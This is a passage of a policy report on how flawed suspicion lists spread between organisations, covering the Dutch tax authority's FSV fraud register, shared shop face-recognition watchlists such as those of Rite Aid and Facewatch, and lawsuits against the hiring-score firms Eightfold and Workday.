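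The FSV also had an export button that let any user copy an unlimited number of entries, with every field, into Excel. Staff used it regularly, sometimes to make extracts for colleagues who had no access to the FSV. The log recorded that someone had pressed the button but not which records they had taken.

The authority used other copies of the FSV in software. Until the summer of 2017, a model for detecting VAT fraud used a fixed list from the FSV as a warning signal. A second model, which screened applications for VAT numbers, used such a list from May 2017 to November 2019. In 2013 the authority used a copy of the database to set up the model that scored applicants for benefits. A fixed list does not change when somebody corrects the original. If an inspector had cleared a trader in 2018 and noted it in the FSV, the second model would have kept flagging the trader until someone loaded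 a new list.

### 536 disclosures

Outside organisations could not log in to the FSV, but staff could use it when answering their questions. In July 2020 ministers told parliament that nobody could establish which information had gone to whom. The accountancy firm PwC then searched about 300,000 emails from 18 shared mailboxes used by the fraud teams. Its *Onderzoek Gegevensdeling met Derden* (2022) reported 536 disclosures to outsiders.

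| What went out | Disclosures | People |
|---|---|---|
| Excel exports from the FSV | 4 | 11,211 |
| Word that someone was, or would be, in the FSV | 343 | 576 |
| Single reports that were also in the FSV | 189 | 275 |
| Total | 536 | 12,062 |

The total may count some people twice. About 90% of the disclosures went to public bodies, including the UWV, the SVB (which pays state pensions), municipalities, the police and prosecutors. Private companies, such as health insurers and consultancies, received information 25 times. Voluntary organisations, including some that manage the finances of people who cannot do so themselves, received it 21 times. Three of the four emails with exports went to consultancies that were probably working for the tax authority, and the fourth went to an employee's private account.

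Few of these disclosures look like a decision to share the list. In 235 cases an official answering a formal request for information also mentioned the FSV. One official answered a municipality's question about a resident's benefits and left a colleague's note underneath the reply, asking him to enter the matter in the FSV. The municipality's own question had prompted the note, but a reader there could easily have thought that the tax authority independently suspected the resident.

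The count is also uncertain. The subject lines of 262 emails mentioned the FSV, typically with the words "booked in FSV". Staff told PwC that they added this afterwards to mark a message as dealt with, so some recipients may never have seen it. PwC doubted that this explained all 262. It also identified some 125 more mailboxes, about 45 of which belonged to individual employees, and expected the true number of disclosures to be much higher.

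### What the listing did to people

The regulator found that an entry in the FSV could lead to closer checks within the tax authority, after which officials might correct a tax return to the person's disadvantage or refuse help with rent, health insurance or childcare costs. Officials automatically refused some requests for a repayment plan or a voluntary debt settlement because the person was listed. People who asked to see their data did not learn of the entry, so they could not dispute it.

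It is less clear how many of the roughly 270,000 people suffered such effects. In September 2022, Van Rij wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) that he planned to tell 220,000 of them that the listing had led to no consequences at the tax authority, or only to explicable ones. By January 2023, more than 6,000 people had themselves reported harm.

The organisations outside the tax authority that are known to have received FSV information looked for cases in which they had acted on it and reported none. This is fairly weak evidence, because they were checking their own conduct years later, but it does make widespread harm through those emails unlikely.

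The FSV, a list that staff used for several taxes and benefits, overlapped with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the same authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made them repay large sums. By June 2021, about 7,000 of the people who had applied for redress over childcare benefits were also in the FSV, or roughly 3% of the citizens listed. Parents affected by the scandal have their own redress organisation, and in November 2021 the regulator separately fined the finance minister for unlawfully processing the nationality of childcare benefit applicants.

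### Press questions, shutdown and a fine

Questions from journalists prompted the tax authority to shut down the FSV. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* sent the questions on 10 February 2020, and the responsible ministers heard of the system eight days later. The authority had held its own critical privacy assessment for 13 months, but its privacy officers first saw it on 20 February. Staff switched the system off on the evening of 27 February.

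That day staff also deleted 143,574 of the 329,629 people and companies in the database during a clean-up. This would have destroyed much of the evidence for tracing copies, but the authority secured a backup from the day before. In April 2023 the finance ministry and the national archivist agreed to preserve the FSV papers permanently, according to a May 2023 letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023).

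The regulator fined the finance minister €3.7 million in April 2022. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, breaks down the fine in *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022).

| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis for the list | €1,000,000 |
| No specific purpose set in advance | €750,000 |
| Incorrect and outdated information | €750,000 |
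| Information kept too long | €250,000 |
| Poor security | €500,000 |
| Internal privacy supervisor consulted over a year late | €450,000 |

The fine comes to less than €14 for each person listed, and none of it went to them. The regulator did not learn that the authority had shared the list until after the minister had replied to its findings. It counted the sharing towards the seriousness of the case instead of fining it separately. The British regulator had ordered a search for unofficial copies in its notice about the Gangs Matrix, but the Dutch regulator did not. As far as ministers could establish, no outside supervisor had ever examined the FSV for its effect on privacy, although Dutch shops need a licence from the same regulator to share a blacklist of suspected thieves.

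### Letters and the search for recipients

By mid-June 2021 the authority had sent more than 200,000 letters telling people they had been in the FSV. By the following spring about 100,000 people had learned why they were listed, and when the authority no longer knew the reason, it said so. In September 2022 Van Rij decided to write to the 220,000 people about the effects before the search for recipients of FSV information was finished, because waiting would have delayed the letters by about 13 weeks. In June 2023 parliament asked the government to tell people truthfully that nobody knew who had received the information.

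The search for recipients was the only remedy that changed other organisations' files. The authority went through PwC's 18 mailboxes again and counted 296 disclosures about 505 people. The 505 cannot include the 11,211 people in the exports, most of which had gone to consultants. The authority also looked for another 79 shared mailboxes, but 31 no longer existed because it closes mailboxes that staff have stopped using and keeps their backups for at most three weeks. In the rest, it found eight relevant emails about eight people, and it had already examined some of those emails. Van Rij acknowledged that these searches could not show what staff had shared by other means.

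The Belastingdienst's *Rapportage Meldpunt FSV-Gegevensdeling* (2024) gives a final count of 300 disclosures about 510 people. The authority asked the recipients to look for any effects and delete the information, and promised to tell each person what it had sent, how, and to which organisation. Municipalities agreed to remove references to the FSV as well as the data, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023). These steps came close to a full recall for those 510 people, who were about 0.2% of everyone listed.

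Copies inside the authority were harder to trace. The search of the 79 mailboxes also found 47 internal emails with lists, most of which showed only whether people were in the FSV. The authority then searched its network drives for recognisable copies, to store them in a secure vault. Van Rij could not rule out that employees had saved individual entries on personal drives.

Telephone calls had left no records to search, so in June 2023 the authority opened a reporting point for people who suspected that someone had received their FSV data. It told them to ask the other organisation themselves because, in its view, tax law and the GDPR forbade it to do so, even with the person's consent. The authority also offered three-way meetings with the other organisation. The Belastingdienst's *Vergaderstuk MT Update Fides* (2023) records its lawyers' advice that it could share no personal data in these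 meetings beyond what it had previously given that organisation under its legal powers. This caution makes some sense, since an official who asks a landlord whether he holds fraud data about a tenant reveals that such data exists. But it left victims to trace the data themselves, as Gene Indenbaum did with his letter from Social Security.

By the end of January 2024, 506 people had contacted the reporting point, and 247 of them suspected that the authority had shared their data, most often with municipalities. Of the 124 cases closed by then, 58 ended because the person did not pursue the request, 44 because the person stopped after sending it, and 14 because the authority could not reach the person again. Only eight reached an agreed conclusion. The authority found no sharing of FSV data in the reports it had examined, but so few cases were completed that this is weak evidence of how often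 sharing occurred. One person told interviewers that they had not sent a request because they feared the other organisation would prepare to work against them.

### Compensation

In January 2023 Van Rij wrote that he needed a law before he could pay people, and that he expected one during 2024. When he wrote, the authority had largely worked out whom it considered entitled to damages for breaches of the GDPR, and it planned to contact people whose entries contained specially protected information, such as health details.

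By 2026 the government had also proposed a separate bill (36675) for ex gratia payments to people whose out-of-court debt settlements the authority had wrongly refused. These payments are for one of the harms the regulator described, not for being on the list itself. Both kinds of payment concern the tax authority's own conduct, and neither requires a municipality or an insurer to check its own files.

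### Passing on a correction

Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects data must tell the recipients, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and must name them on request. World-Check's owner has the same duties under British law. The duties also apply when an organisation erases data, which it must do if it held the data unlawfully. Since the FSV had no legal basis, the duty to erase an entry did not depend on proving it false. An EU directive from 1995 had already required similar notices before the FSV began.

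The GDPR's definition of a recipient excludes public authorities that obtain data for a particular inquiry under national or EU law. This could exclude a municipality checking one resident's benefits, and 44% of the disclosures PwC found were replies to formal requests. But the stronger argument is probably that a lawful request for someone's income does not cover an unlawful fraud flag that an official adds to the reply.

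The EU's Court of Justice extended the duty to tell others in *Proximus* (C-129/21), decided in October 2022. Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company, published telephone directories with details supplied by other operators. A customer of Telenet, one of those operators, asked Proximus to leave his number out, and it did. A later update from Telenet did not mark the number as private, and Proximus's system automatically published it again. The Court held that Proximus must take suitable measures to notify the operator that supplied the number, and the directory publishers Proximus had passed it to, that the customer had withdrawn his consent. If several companies rely on the same consent, the customer can withdraw it by contacting any one of them. Proximus also had to take reasonable steps to inform search engines.

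The Court recognised that a correction must reach the source of an error as well as the copies, or the next update will restore the error. But the case concerned consent, which the tax authority never sought, so people in the FSV cannot directly use the rule about contacting one company. They can argue from the Court's reasoning, which rested partly on every data holder's general duty to ensure and demonstrate that it complies with the law.

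### Naming the recipients

In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21), a man asked the Austrian postal service who had received his data. It replied in general terms about business customers and later listed types of recipient, such as advertisers, charities and political parties. In January 2023, the Court held that he was entitled to the recipients' actual identities. An organisation may give only categories if it cannot identify the recipients, or if it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

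In its 2023 answers to questions from the MP Pieter Omtzigt (Rijksoverheid, *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Omtzigt*), the Dutch government accepted the ruling. It promised to name the organisations that had received FSV information, except for criminal justice bodies, which it would identify only by category. It also pointed out that the law can restrict access during a fraud investigation, which may temporarily prevent the person from having errors corrected.

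Even a complete list of recipients would not tell a person why the authority had suspected them. In 2022 and 2023 the Dutch Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled that the reason for a fraud investigation is not in itself personal data. It relied on earlier EU case law about legal analysis. People may see the personal facts in the file but must challenge the reasoning by appealing against a decision, such as one to stop a benefit. That route is of little use to someone whom a recipient has treated with suspicion without issuing a formal decision. (The EU Court's *SCHUFA* ruling, on when a credit score counts as a decision, concerns a different right.)

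The missing recipient log weakens both duties. An organisation that does not know whom it told can truthfully say that notifying or naming the recipients is impossible. The Court's main example of impossibility was recipients who are not yet known, which suggests that it was thinking of future disclosures rather than forgotten ones. It did not decide whether an organisation may rely on an impossibility caused by its own failure to keep records. The GDPR requires organisations to record the categories of recipients, but it does not expressly require a log of who received each person's data. The regulator fined the tax authority for poor security, including inadequate logs, but the fine cannot identify who received data through more than six years of exports and telephone calls.

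The reporting point did find one unlawful disclosure. In 2012 an adviser at a foundation was trying to limit how much the tax authority was withholding from a client. According to the adviser, the authority told him it was investigating the client for fraud, and the client says the foundation then stopped helping. The authority does not count this as an FSV case because it did not enter the client in the FSV until 2013. It could confirm the contact more than ten years later because an official had noted it and the client could produce the adviser's email.

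## Face-recognition watchlists shared between shops

Once a shop adds a photograph to a shared face-recognition watchlist, cameras at every other shop on the system start checking for that face, and staff who have never met the person get an alert when there is a match. Nobody has to send the information on, whereas officials at the Dutch tax authority had to pass each suspicion to outsiders by email, spreadsheet or telephone.

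### From a suspected theft to an alert

To add someone they suspect of stealing or of threatening a colleague to the watchlist, staff upload a picture, usually from the shop's security cameras, with a note about the incident. This step is called enrolment. According to a briefing by the British campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026), software then converts every face that passes the entrance camera into a *biometric template*, a numerical description of its features, and compares it with the faces on the watchlist. If the similarity score for a comparison is above a preset threshold, the software alerts staff, who deal with the person under the shop's own policy.

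If staff enrol the wrong person, software that works perfectly can still flag an innocent customer at every branch she visits. A blurred picture of the right person triggers alerts for strangers who resemble it, in any town where a shop uses the list. Those strangers are not on the list, so they have no entry to correct. Each shop that joins also adds false matches, because its customers are compared with the list too.

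### One photograph, 900 alerts

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020. It did not tell customers and instructed staff not to reveal the system to them or to the media. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) sued the company in December 2023. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, so no court tested them. Many of the allegations are based on the company's own alert records from December 2019 to July 2020.

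Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and its watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The company generally kept the pictures indefinitely. Its rules called for even lighting, a face turned to the camera and no glasses, but staff regularly enrolled blurred or dark images, and sometimes photographs of a video monitor. One employee told the software supplier that most of the images from the cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night.

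An alert on a Rite Aid employee's phone showed the enrolled picture, the new picture and an instruction. For most entries the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The software calculated a confidence score for the match, but the alert generally left it out. Some alerts warned that the match was only "probable", but Rite Aid had never trained its staff to compare faces. Employees were supposed to check a match by calling out the person's name, but most entries had no name.

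In one five-day period, a single enrolment set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, from New York to Los Angeles, and staff asked several customers to leave because of them. The complaint describes three other entries in detail.

| Where staff enrolled the face | Alerts by July 2020 | Where the alerts occurred | Results that staff recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bronx, May 2020 | Over 1,000 | Over 99% in or near Los Angeles | For under 3% of alerts, all "Bad Match" |
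| Near Seattle, November 2019 | Hundreds | Over half around New York, under 10% around Seattle | For a minority of alerts, over three quarters of them "Bad Match" |
| Norfolk, Virginia, November 2019 | Hundreds | Mostly around Detroit, New York and Philadelphia | Over 100 marked "Bad Match" |

Staff who received the alerts could see these errors, but Rite Aid did not act on what they knew. Staff recorded no result for about two thirds of alerts, and the company kept entries active after numerous bad matches. It could have caught many of these errors without asking anyone, because more than 2,000 alerts came so soon after another alert for the same face in a distant city that one person could not plausibly have caused both.

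Rite Aid staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match, and her mother told the company that she had missed work because the child was so distraught. In another case, employees called the police and asked a Black woman to leave, even though they described the watchlist picture as "a white lady with blonde hair". Low-confidence alerts were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where they were not the largest group.

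### What Rite Aid had to delete

The proposed order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC's announcement, the company also had to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms or other products built with them, and direct third parties to do the same. This goes further than the British regulator's order on informal gang lists because it also covers software trained on the pictures. The order needed approval from the bankruptcy court and a federal district court before it could take effect.

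If Rite Aid used another automated biometric security system, it would have to notify people in writing when it enrolled them and when it acted against them because of an alert. It would also have to investigate complaints and answer them in writing. A shopper would then know whom to challenge, as a credit applicant does when a lender names the agency behind a refusal. But an FTC guide for businesses explained that these duties applied only to future systems. The terms the FTC announced did not require Rite Aid to contact anyone whom staff had wrongly accused between 2012 and 2020, and the company had no names for most entries. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, before the ban ended, so the notice rules probably never helped a customer.

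Deletion could not undo calls that staff had already made to the police. As with the Gangs Matrix, it also removed evidence that a wrongly accused person might have used.

### Facewatch's national list

Unlike Rite Aid's list, which served one company, the list run by the British firm Facewatch is shared by competing retailers. In a letter closing its investigation of the firm, the British regulator, the ICO, said the service includes a "shared national facial recognition watchlist". A subscriber can receive an alert about someone whom another organisation uploaded. The subscribers include B&M, Home Bargains, Sports Direct, Farmfoods and Spar, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026), and Sainsbury's uses the system too.

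It makes sense for retailers to share watchlists, because a thief known at one shop can go to the next. But a shop can add someone on suspicion alone, without a conviction. Fortune (2022) made this point about the list used by the supermarket chain Southern Co-op. Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO that year that the chain was adding customers to secret lists without due process and could bar them from several shops at once.

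By then the ICO was already investigating Facewatch. In February 2022 it had told the firm that its practices breached data protection law in several ways, including how long it kept data, how it handled data about alleged crimes and how it treated children. According to the law firm Wiggin, Facewatch responded by concentrating on repeat or significant offenders, appointing a data protection officer and excluding people classed as vulnerable. In March 2023 the ICO accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose and decided that no regulatory action was required. The steps Facewatch took are blacked out in the published letter, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether those steps would stop a false entry from spreading. The ICO said it would look again if anyone reported further incidents.

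Facewatch then announced that the ICO had found it "fully compliant" with data protection law. In May 2023 the ICO told the firm that this was misleading, because its decision covered only certain aspects of the processing at one moment in time. Facewatch apologised and deleted the wording within a day, and the ICO added a clarification to its own blog. But the claim survives in the title of a trade magazine article, Police Professional's *Facewatch facial recognition system fully compliant with data protection legislation, says ICO*. Facewatch's own summary of its standing is now accurate, but it quotes the ICO's conclusion about the firm's legitimate purpose and leaves out the breaches.

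### "Human error"

On 29 April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) reports that he had bought one packet of cat treats for £7 on that visit, and that the shop's video confirmed this. B&M apologised and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused. Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner's Office on his behalf. The facial-recognition company Facewatch called the mistake human error, not a failure of the technology.

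That is probably true, but the software seems to have correctly recognised Long as the man staff had wrongly recorded as a thief. Better face matching would only have made him more likely to be thrown out.

Warren Rajah, by contrast, was not on the watchlist. Staff at a Sainsbury's in south London took away his shopping and told him to leave after the system produced an alert about someone else. To establish that he was not listed, he had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of his face. Sainsbury's and Facewatch again blamed the staff. In February 2026 a Home Bargains shop in Chester removed Ian Clayton, 67, whom the system had wrongly connected to a theft, according to Donaldson's *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him* (2026). In August staff at the Sainsbury's in East Dulwich, London, ejected Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter,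 although he had scanned his purchases and his loyalty card. *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026) reports that the company suspended the system at that shop and said staff had mishandled a valid alert.

Facewatch says its system is 99.98% accurate and reports sending more than 50,000 alerts in a month. If the percentage refers to alerts, about ten of them were wrong. If it refers to faces scanned, the system makes one mistake for every 5,000 people who walk in, or perhaps one a day at a busy supermarket. Either way, the percentage excludes cases like Long's, where the match was right but the accusation was wrong, and Rajah's, where staff approached the wrong customer.

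Nobody outside the company knows how often this happens. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) reports that the group was in contact with 21 people in a year whom shops had wrongly flagged. There were probably others who did not contact the group. It also cites a former security guard who told the Guardian that shops had put innocent people on the list for "malicious reasons". One guard's account cannot show how common this is, but a shared list would send a malicious entry to as many shops as an honest one.

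Facewatch runs the list centrally, so a single deletion should end the alerts about Long at every subscriber, an advantage that the travellers and taxpayers in the earlier cases did not have. Any notes that guards had already made would remain, as with searches of the US watchlist. Records may also spread further beyond Facewatch's control. Stan (2026) reported in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* that in July 2026 the firm was planning to alert the police within about four seconds when a flagged shopper entered a store. If an officer records such an alert, the police hold a copy that Facewatch cannot delete.

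Shopkeepers also warn one another directly by posting pictures of suspects in messaging groups. Reliable evidence about these groups is scarce, partly because they have no central log that an auditor could read. If someone posted a screenshot of an alert there, deleting the entry at Facewatch would not remove the picture from members' phones.

### A separate list for each supermarket

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket co-operative, tested a face-recognition system that keeps watchlist errors from spreading between shops. From 8 February to 7 September 2024, 25 of its supermarkets each used the system with their own watchlist and did not share entries. Staff could list only people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways, and no one under 18. Two trained employees had to verify each match before anyone acted on it.

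The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that cameras in the supermarkets' trial scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting repeat visits, and that the software deleted 99.999% of them within a minute. The software raised 1,742 alerts, about one for every 130,000 scans. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these alerts but not the other 534 (31%). Some of the unconfirmed alerts may have been correct, but a shop that acted on every alert would have risked confronting hundreds more innocent people. During the trial, the supermarkets raised the threshold for an alert from 90% to 92.5%.

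The commissioner, Michael Webster, found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. He added that the software came from overseas and had not been trained on New Zealand's population, so his office could not be fully confident about its effect on Māori and Pacific people.

Later counts of the people whom staff wrongly approached were higher. When the trial ended, Foodstuffs North Island reported one misidentification and four cases in which staff established a customer's identity only after speaking to them. Three months later its evaluator, the analytics firm Scarlatti, counted nine wrong approaches, two of which ended with staff asking the person to leave. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, by Sagen, a critic of the trial, examined the commissioner's full report and found up to 13 failures of the checking process. In another 104 cases the shops'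 notes were too poor to tell what had happened. Counting all 117 as errors would put the failure rate at about 7% of alerts. That is surely too high, but the true rate cannot be worked out from the records.

Staff wrongly removed a woman from a supermarket in Rotorua, and in December 2024 she took a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025). Such a mistake can still happen with a local list, but the same entry can't cause alerts in other shops. If Rite Aid had confined each entry to the shop where it was made, the Bronx photograph would have caused fewer than 1% of its thousand alerts.

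When each shop keeps its own watchlist, someone banned for assault at one supermarket can enter another unnoticed. Foodstuffs North Island's trial of local lists still seems to have reduced harm. Its *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) gives Scarlatti's estimate that serious harmful behaviour fell by 16%, or around 100 incidents. The estimate is shaky because Foodstuffs commissioned the evaluation and some of the comparison shops stopped reporting regularly, as Sagen points out. It also doesn't measure how much more harm a shared list would have prevented.

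Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) keeps the separate lists and raises the threshold to 93%. Two employees must now check the evidence and the picture before they enrol anyone. Entries expire after at most two years, or three months for accomplices. Staff review the lists every quarter and look for entries that cause too many false alerts, a check that would have caught the Bronx photograph. The co-operative keeps a record of each alert, without the face image, for three years so that an auditor can count errors after the images are deleted.

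The removal procedure works less well for someone in Long's position. A person asking to come off the list should state the shop, the date and time of the incident, and what happened, but someone who did nothing wrong may not know these details. They can first ask the shop whether it has listed them, but only if they know which shop to ask.

### Permission before sharing

Dutch law puts a check earlier, before companies exchange names. A business that wants to share a blacklist of suspected fraudsters may need a licence from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the regulator that fined the tax authority. The regulator grants one only if sharing is necessary and the applicant has adequate safeguards for the people on the list, such as a protocol for collecting and passing on their data (Bodewits, *Dutch supervisory authority rejects license application for blacklist permit*). It refused VODIOM,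 an association of small and medium-sized businesses that wanted to share a list of possible fraudsters among companies in different sectors. It had earlier refused Fraudehelpdesk, a fraud-reporting service, because it had no working protocol. The regulator says it will license lists where privacy is guaranteed.

The British regulator told Facewatch about its breaches when the shared list was already in use, whereas a Dutch applicant for a licence has to show its safeguards before there are any copies to recall. But the licensing process covers an organisation's rules, not its individual entries. A protocol would have protected Long only if it had required someone to watch the video before accusing him.

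## Applicant and credit scores made by one firm and used by another

A shopper flagged by a face-recognition system finds out that something is wrong when a guard stops her, but an online job applicant who scores badly gets the same email as other rejected applicants, or no reply. She may not know that software scored her, or that a firm other than the employer supplies it. If she finds out and complains, that firm can say that it only produced a number and the employer made the decision. The employer can say, often truthfully, that it doesn't know how the firm arrived at the number. Credit bureaus and banks have divided the work this way for decades.

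A score is also harder to dispute than a false match. Sandra Cortez, the car buyer whom TransUnion linked to a sanctioned woman, could show that she had a different birth date. A candidate who scores 2.5 out of 5 cannot show that she would have been good at a job she never got. She can only check the information behind the score for errors, such as a wrong job title or a missing year, which she can do only if she sees it.

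### A match score from 0 to 5

In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, a Californian company, on behalf of everyone in the United States whom its tools had assessed for a job. They say that PayPal and Microsoft both used its software. Bhaumik, a project manager, had applied to Microsoft in July 2025 for a post on its responsible AI work and received an automated rejection two days later. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, had applied for two senior jobs at PayPal on 17 December 2025, using a form whose web address included "eightfold.ai/careers". Neither woman got an interview.

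The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed by Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, opened the case. It describes the software mainly from Eightfold's marketing, patent and privacy policy. No court has tested the description, but the account of the scoring method comes largely from a post by one of the company's engineers.

A language model first compares the applicant's CV with the job description. It matches meaning as well as words, so a machine-learning engineer at a payments company can resemble a data scientist at an insurer. The software then measures how far the applicant's skills overlap with those the job needs, and how her past and predicted future job titles compare with the vacancy. It also estimates how closely she resembles the hiring manager and successful people in the role, and how likely she is to join such a company. A model trained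 on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs then combines these results into a prediction of success. The employer gets a score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and a ranked list.

The plaintiffs allege in their complaint that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates, and often discard the others before anyone has looked at their applications. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they also allege that the software labels people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

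Eightfold says each score measures the match between one candidate and one job and does not follow the candidate to other employers. If so, PayPal's score for Kistler never reaches Microsoft, but her profile may still be reused. The complaint says Eightfold's privacy policy allows the company to keep an applicant's data and use it to assess her for other jobs, and that the profile may include inferences about her attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. A mistake in the profile could then lower her separate score at each employer, even if the employers shared no information with each other.

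The complaint does not identify an error in either woman's profile or give their scores, which neither has seen. It also doesn't prove that the scores caused the rejections. A low score might explain an automated rejection after two days, but so might a screening question or a filled vacancy. The plaintiffs' case is about not being able to find out. "I deserve to know what's being collected about me," Kistler told the New York Times, as quoted in the National Law Review.

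### Is the score a consumer report?

The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, like TransUnion, and that its output is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act's broad definition of a consumer report covers information about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that an agency supplies for decisions about jobs, credit or insurance. An agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information, for a fee, to provide reports to third parties.

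If the Act applies, an employer needs the applicant's written permission to get the report and must show her a copy before rejecting her. The scoring firm must make the employer certify that it will follow these rules. Kistler and Bhaumik say none of this happened. They don't have to prove that the software was biased or the scores wrong, because the Act sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation. The California law they also rely on sets a minimum of $10,000.

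Eightfold denies the allegations. In April 2026 it moved to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the Act does not cover software that analyses information applicants provide themselves (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). It has also told the press that it does not scrape social media (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*).

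The dispute depends largely on whose information goes into the score. A company that sells spreadsheet software does not become a credit bureau when an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort its own applicants' CVs, but a firm that adds facts from elsewhere, including what it learned about the applicant when she applied to another company, looks much more like one. The plaintiffs' best evidence is the privacy policy, which they say lists LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow as sources. That may be consistent with Eightfold's statement if, for example, applicants link those accounts themselves. The plaintiffs also stress that the model was trained on a billion or more career histories, but this point is weaker because data about other people is not obviously a report on Kistler.

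The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which helps to enforce the Act, had taken a view close to the plaintiffs' in October 2024. Its guidance, *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024), concluded that employers could not use such scores from third parties without following the Act. In a passage that the complaint quotes, the bureau reasoned that a firm could be "assembling" or "evaluating" information if its scores used data from other employers or public sources. It added that collecting workers' data to train a scoring algorithm could also count.

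FindLaw reports that the Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025. The guidance never bound the courts, and the wording of the Act has not changed. But a scoring firm can now point out that the bureau no longer supports the plaintiffs' reading, and an applicant can't expect the bureau to bring the case for her.

One earlier ruling helps Eightfold. In 2015 a federal magistrate judge in California held that the results of LinkedIn's "Reference Search", which showed employers the names of people who had worked at the same company as an applicant, were not consumer reports (Mintz, 2015). LinkedIn's users had supplied their work histories in order to share them, and the search gave employers people to call but did not rate the applicant. A score that ranks an applicant against her competitors is closer to what the Act was meant to cover.

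*The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion article in TechTarget, argues that courts should not stretch a law from the 1970s to cover AI developers and should leave the question to legislators. The complaint argues that Congress had computers in mind. During the debate in 1970, a member of Congress warned of people reduced to "impersonal 'blips'" in a machine that could make them unemployable. That shows what worried Congress, but it does not settle whether a company that supplies software to employers is an agency.

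Eightfold moved the case from a state court to a federal one, where the Supreme Court's decision in Ramirez's case against TransUnion requires concrete harm. Kistler's position is better than that of the 6,332 people whose alerts may never have left TransUnion's files, since she alleges that Eightfold sent her report to employers. But the Fourth Circuit later ruled that a third party must have read and understood the report. That ruling, which does not bind judges in California, would raise an odd problem if a program discarded a low-scoring application before any person saw it. If the federal court found no concrete harm, it would normally have to return the case to the state court.

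Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on Eightfold's motion on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by the start of September, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). A decision for the plaintiffs at this stage would mean only that their allegations, if true, amount to a breach.

### Workday as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, another supplier of hiring software, tests a different way to hold such a firm responsible. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, but not the employers, in February 2023.

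American laws against job discrimination mostly apply to employers, and Workday argued that it was not one. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that an employer's agent can also be liable. An agent is someone the employer has given part of its traditional role, in this case rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that the ruling relied heavily on how much of the decision the software allegedly made. A program that only applies an employer's own fixed rule, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence, would not make its supplier an agent. Lin rejected a separate argument by the plaintiff, Mobley, that Workday was an employment agency.

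Her reasoning closes a loophole. If only the employer could be liable, and the employer knew nothing about how the software chose, it would be hard to hold anyone to account for a biased selection. This approach would weaken Eightfold's defence that employers use its software internally, since an agent also works on the employer's behalf.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over from across the country to join the age claim. Workday had told her that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned. In March 2026 she held that the age discrimination law's ban on practices with a disproportionate effect protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported.

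Lin's order of 22 June 2026 let two more kinds of claim proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that applicants outside California can rely on the state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools at its headquarters there. Under that law, Workday could be liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers were liable. The order also revived a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. She alleges that the software can screen people out for signs of medical leave, such as gaps in a work history.

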